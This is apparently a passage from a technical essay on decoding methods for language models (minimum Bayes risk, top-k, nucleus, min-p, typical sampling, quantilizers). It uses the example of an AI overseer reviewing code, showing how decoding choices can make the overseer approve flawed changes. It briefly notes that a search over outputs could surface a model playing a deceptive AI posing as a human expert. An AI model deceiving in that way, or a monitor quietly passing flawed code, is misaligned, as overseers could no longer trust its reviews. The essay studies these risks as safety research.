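Small details of the function can undo this. If a blank reply had no penalty, it would have the highest utility, so it needs one too. A penalty of 2 against either verdict would give it a utility of −1.84. The order of the two arguments also matters. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, point out that many common metrics give a different score when the candidate and the reference are swapped. Here, swapping them would give flagging a penalty of 7.2 and approving a penalty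 of 0.2, so the method would approve.

The rule's reliability depends on the number of candidates. Suppose reviewers flag this kind of flaw 20% of the time and wrongly flag sound code 5% of the time, with no blanks.

| Candidates | Warnings needed to flag | Flawed change flagged | Sound change flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 89% | 40% |
| 30 | 3 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 3% |

With ten candidates, this rule is the same as the earlier one, which flags a change if any sample flags it. With a hundred, it separates the two kinds of change well, whereas a majority vote would approve nearly all changes of both kinds.

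The calculation also shows that the share of reviewers who object is not the probability of a flaw. If 20% of reviewers object to a change, and only 5% would object if the code were sound, the flaw is probably real, even though most reviewers missed it. An overseer would do better to estimate the probability that the change is dangerous and then weigh the consequences of each decision. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) studies a rule of this kind. Its method scores each reply against several possible states of affairs, rather than against other replies, and weights the scores by how probable each state is.

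They tried it on reviews of scientific papers, where the unknown state was the score the paper deserved, and on replies to mathematics students, where it was the right teaching strategy. When the method chose among 64 candidate reviews from a Mistral model, a separate scoring model's rating for useful, actionable advice rose from 1.92 to 2.26 on a four-point scale. For tutoring, the chosen replies beat single samples 54% of the time.

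They also tested a more cautious rule, which ignores the probabilities and picks the reply that does best in the worst plausible case. It won only 39% of the tutoring comparisons, although it seems a natural choice for safety. The plausible strategies often included giving a generic reply or telling the student the solution, so the rule favoured replies that suited those strategies. For reviews, it usually beat a single sample by a smaller margin, and in one test it got worse as the number of candidates grew. An overseer that always prepared for the worst case might similarly settle on warnings too vague to act on.

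Weighting the losses by probability avoids this, but the probabilities must be estimated. The model that Daheim and Gurevych trained to predict reviewers' scores was right only about a third of the time. Their method still improved the reviews, and the results hardly changed when they replaced these predictions with ones based on the human reviews. This suggests much of the gain came from choosing generally better reviews and little from knowing what score each paper deserved.

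## Typical sampling and other ways of restricting the choice of words

Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs many finished replies to choose from. Truncation sampling takes much less compute because it writes only one. At every step, it removes some tokens from the model's next-token distribution, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and draws a token. Most versions remove only unlikely tokens, but locally typical sampling can also remove the most likely token, which makes it a more direct response to bland text.

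### Rules that keep the likeliest token

Three common rules always keep the most probable token:

- Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, for example 40.
- Nucleus sampling, or top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95.
- Min-p sampling keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as probable as the likeliest one, usually 5% to 10%.

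Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether the probability is concentrated on one token or spread over many, while nucleus sampling and min-p adjust the number. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, designed min-p for high temperatures, which make unlikely tokens more probable. In one example, the model completes a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the dispersion of something. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at a temperature of 1, but only 34.4% at a temperature of 3. At the higher temperature, min-p allows only "light" and "sunlight", while nucleus sampling also allows "water" and "a".

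In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt explains why removing unlikely words should help. Log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives to the actual next word approaches zero, so the model learns to give every word a little probability. On this account, a good truncation rule would bring an imitator closer to the expert by removing words that the expert would never have used.

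But a truncation rule can exclude reasonable words too. At the start of a document, a GPT-2 model gives "is" more than 95% of the probability after "My name", so nucleus sampling at 0.95 excludes "was" and every other continuation. Hewitt's alternative, eta-sampling, keeps any token whose probability is above a default threshold, and lowers the threshold when the distribution has high entropy. Human raters found its long documents more plausible than those from nucleus sampling, though still less plausible than human-written ones.

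### How locally typical sampling works

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, start from research suggesting that speakers avoid words that carry very little or very much information. Their method chooses each token as follows:

1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w).
2. For each token w, compute the distance between its surprisal and the entropy, | −log₂ p(w) − H |.
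3. Keep the tokens with the smallest distances, adding them one at a time until their combined probability reaches a threshold τ.
4. Rescale the probabilities of these tokens and draw one.

Typical sampling takes about as much computation as nucleus sampling. The two methods differ when the model is unsure of the next word. When it is almost certain, the entropy is close to zero and the most likely token is also the most typical, so both methods do the same thing.

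Meister and colleagues call their condition "locally" typical because it applies to each word. It is stricter than the condition for the typical set, which concerns only the average surprisal of a whole text and where a very predictable phrase can therefore offset a garbled one.

The stricter condition doesn't always move text away from the mode. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the surprisal of heads differs from the entropy by 0.23 bits, and the surprisal of tails differs by 0.35 bits. The method therefore keeps only heads if τ is 0.6 or less and returns the all-heads sequence, which is the mode, while a higher τ keeps both sides and makes the method the same as ancestral sampling.

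In human text from three tasks, Meister and colleagues found that the difference between each word's surprisal and the entropy clustered around zero. This supports their idea less than it seems to, because entropy is by definition the expected surprisal, so the average difference would be near zero for any text that the model predicts accurately. The narrowness of the cluster is better evidence, though it may come partly from nearly certain words, for which surprisal and entropy are both close to zero.

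### The code review

Suppose that each reply in the original code review begins with a different word, and that this word determines the rest of the reply. The rules can then be applied to each reply as a single symbol. The entropy is 5.97 bits. The surprisal of each detailed wording differs from the entropy by 0.67 bits, that of the blank reply by 2.33 bits, and that of "Looks good" by 2.91 bits.

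| Rule | Flags the flaw | "Looks good" | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | About 56% | 15% | 10% |
| Min-p, 10% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Min-p, 5% | 60% | 12% | 8% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.8 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The nucleus figure assumes that the rule picks 60 of the 80 equally likely detailed wordings at random. Min-p at 10% removes every wording with a probability below 0.012, including all the detailed ones, while min-p at 5% removes nothing. Both settings are in the range that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

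Typical sampling does best here because it removes the two short replies and nothing else, which makes each of the sixty warnings and twenty detailed approvals 1.25 times as likely as before. But the result depends on τ. Above 0.8 it keeps the blank reply, and above 0.88 it also keeps "Looks good", so a common setting such as 0.95 would change nothing.

The result also depends on phrasing. Suppose all the warnings begin with "There" and all the detailed approvals with "This", as in the greedy decoding example. The surprisal of "This" is 2.32 bits and that of "There" is 0.74, so "This" is slightly closer to the first word's entropy of about 1.57 bits. With τ at 0.8, typical sampling keeps both words and again flags the flaw 75% of the time, but nucleus sampling at 0.8 now does the same. With τ at 0.2, typical sampling keeps only "This" and approves the change every time.

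### Ratings of stories and summaries

A τ of 0.2 is not an extreme choice. Meister and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for stories generated with a version of GPT-2 Large, and 0.95 for news summaries generated with BART. For each method and task, five raters scored each of 200 texts from 1 to 5.

| Text | Stories | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.12 | 4.31 |
| Ancestral sampling | 4.13 | 4.29 |
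| Beam search, size 5 | – | 4.35 |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 4.13 | 4.31 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.26 |
| Typical, τ = 0.2 | 4.15 | 4.27 |
| Typical, τ = 0.95 | 4.13 | 4.32 |

The standard errors are 0.02 for stories and 0.03 for summaries, so these scores barely distinguish the methods. They don't even distinguish the models from people, which suggests that the ratings were too coarse to compare the methods.

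Typical sampling had a clearer advantage in avoiding repetition. Most values of τ gave stories about as repetitive as human ones, while many settings of top-k and nucleus sampling gave more repetitive ones. However, nucleus sampling at its best setting did as well as typical sampling. The stories with τ at 0.2 had the highest ratings but the lowest score on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing (0.78, against 0.88 to 0.96 for the other methods). For an imitator, that resemblance matters more than whether readers like a particular text.

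One practitioner tried typical sampling on a text generator with regular users and gave it up after a few days because the writing had become noticeably worse. The text tended to turn strange at the start of a passage or a new paragraph, where it could continue in many ways. The practitioner argues that the method wrongly treats a point with many possible continuations as one where the text is about to say something odd.

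A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a new paragraph begins with "The" 10% of the time and otherwise with any of 900 words that each have a probability of 0.1%. The entropy is 9.3 bits. Each rare word has a surprisal of 10.0 bits, which is closer to the entropy than the 3.3 bits of "The", so typical sampling with any τ up to 0.9 excludes the most common opening. A writer who never began a paragraph with "The" would soon seem odd, even if each alternative was acceptable.

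### The dispute over min-p

Later work on truncation has mostly concerned min-p. Nguyen and colleagues reported that it improved both accuracy and creative writing, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a Mistral model at a temperature of 1.5 solved 18.4% with min-p and 0.7% with nucleus sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, it solved 35.2% with min-p and 36.1% with nucleus sampling, so the lower temperature was more accurate with either method.

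Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence for min-p and concluded that it did not support the original paper's claims. That paper had left out a third of the human ratings, those for plain sampling. With these included, and after correction for multiple tests, min-p was significantly better in only one of twelve comparisons, which was for quality at a temperature of 3.

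Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the methods on GSM8K at 31 temperatures, with up to six settings per method. When each method received the same amount of tuning, min-p performed about as well as the others, although with a different prompt format it scored higher than them for two of twelve models. Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human study in response, but min-p scored highest only in conditions where the scores were lower than those achieved at other settings. They also withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, which they had based on a search for the term.

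*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) helps explain both results. La Rosa tested thirteen open models on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Among the six models that held their accuracy and had a full comparison, no truncation rule reliably improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, and the data rule out gains above about 9. At a temperature of 1.3, six of the thirteen models lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro. La Rosa tested truncation on four of these, and the best rule restored accuracy to within six points of its level at 0.7.

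The comparison suggests that truncation mainly offsets the harm done by a high temperature, though it used only 50 questions per test and models of up to 12 billion parameters, and it did not include typical sampling. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) finds that even nucleus sampling and min-p fail above a temperature of 2, and proposes a rule that keeps the same tokens at any temperature. *p-less Sampling* (2025) removes the need to set a threshold. Neither problem matters much for a model that imitates an expert, since raising the temperature above 1 makes its answers less like the expert's.

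### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, a method from AI safety, is similar to truncation but ranks whole actions by a score for how good they are. A q-quantilizer keeps the best-scoring actions until it has a fraction q of the trusted distribution's probability, and samples from these. It includes only part of the boundary action's probability, so that the total kept is exactly q and no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer imitates the demonstrators when q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, chooses the highest-scoring action that they ever take.

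Nucleus sampling is nearly a quantilizer for single tokens, with the token's own probability as the score. Typical sampling uses closeness to the entropy as the score. Neither score measures whether a token leads to a good answer. A quantilizer can use a more relevant score, but its limit on risk holds even if the score is wrong. In the code review, a quantilizer with q = 0.6 could warn every time if its score rewarded finding the flaw. One with q = 0.32 could approve every time if its score were based on engineers who prefer approvals, and the density ratio would still be only about 3.1.

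Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real goal. In one, the score for a hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent learned to lean until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning on the real goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game.

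A language model could supply the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes prompting a model to write as a good and capable person, drawing about 1/q replies and returning the best. The post argues that this probably achieves little, because whatever makes the replies more powerful also makes them less like ordinary human behaviour. Drawing a thousand replies takes a thousand times as much computation as drawing one and gives only about ten bits of selection. The search might also find a reply in which the model plays a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. A commenter worried less about the trade-off between power and similarity to human behaviour than about the base distribution being unsafe to begin with.

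The choice of base distribution also changes what the limit means. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, notes that a language model with a prompt can be seen as a quantilizer of human text, where q is the probability that a person would write that prompt. If that probability is one in a billion, harmful replies could be up to a billion times as common as in human writing generally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limited optimisation because it expects the loss of planning ability to outweigh the added safety.

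### How small cuts add up

MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Truncation has the same weakness because it makes a new cut at every token. If a rule always keeps at least a share t of the probability, rescaling makes each surviving token at most 1/t times as likely. A sequence of T tokens can then become up to (1/t)ᵀ times as likely, a bound that grows exponentially with length when t is less than 1.

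| Share kept at each step | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 23,000 |
| 0.95 | 1.7 | 169 | 2 × 10²² |
| 0.90 | 2.9 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |

With τ at 0.2, the limit for 100 tokens is about 8 × 10⁶⁹. The limit is 30 for both minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 candidates and choosing the best of 30 samples by any score, however long the reply is.

These are worst cases, since the rules can't keep part of a token and so often keep more probability than they have to. If a reply passes through fifty steps that keep 99% of the probability and fifty that keep 96%, its ratio is about 13. Top-k and min-p have no fixed t, so a single step can raise the ratio by more. In the code review, min-p at 10% kept only a fifth of the probability, which made "Looks good" five times as likely.

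Because the rule rescales at every step, it also changes the relative probabilities of the replies that survive. In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) give an example in which this reverses which of two texts is more probable. They compared the usual method with one that makes the same cuts but rescales only once, over whole texts. The second method preserves the model's relative probabilities, but its texts were usually less like human writing, and the usual method's texts were longer and less repetitive. This is probably because each rescaling slightly raises a reply's probability and a long reply is rescaled more times than a short one, which offsets some of the model's bias towards short or repetitive text.

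These restrictions also exclude much of what the expert would have written. If a rule keeps exactly 95% of the probability at each step, a 100-token reply drawn from the expert's own distribution has about a 99.4% chance of containing at least one excluded token. This usually does little harm, because a similar wording is still allowed. But if the rule excludes the name of the faulty function, no other word can replace it.

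### Wording and judgement

Light truncation would help an overseer somewhat, because it prevents a single very unlikely token from derailing a reply. Typical sampling can also remove stock phrases. But these rules depend only on probabilities, so they treat sound and mistaken verdicts alike. When only twenty of the detailed wordings flag the flaw and sixty approve, typical sampling with τ at 0.8 raises warnings from 20% to 25% and approvals from 72% to 75%. If the stock reply were "Don't merge this" instead of "Looks good", the method would delete the expert's clearest warning. An objection that the expert makes once in a thousand reviews would also be among the first replies removed.

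La Rosa's results suggest the same. As the temperature rose, the fragile models increasingly ran on until they hit the length limit, or never stated an answer, but the share of all replies that stated a wrong answer did not rise. Truncation sampling therefore had broken replies to repair, which is different from correcting a model that finishes its reply with a wrong answer.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing the probability of answers with their correctness for eight decoding methods, including top-k and nucleus sampling. Stricter settings almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. Among answers to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently more likely to be correct. Across questions, however, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct,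 especially in mathematics. So an overseer's probabilities may help a developer decide which questions to send to a person, but they are a poor guide for choosing among its answers to the same question.
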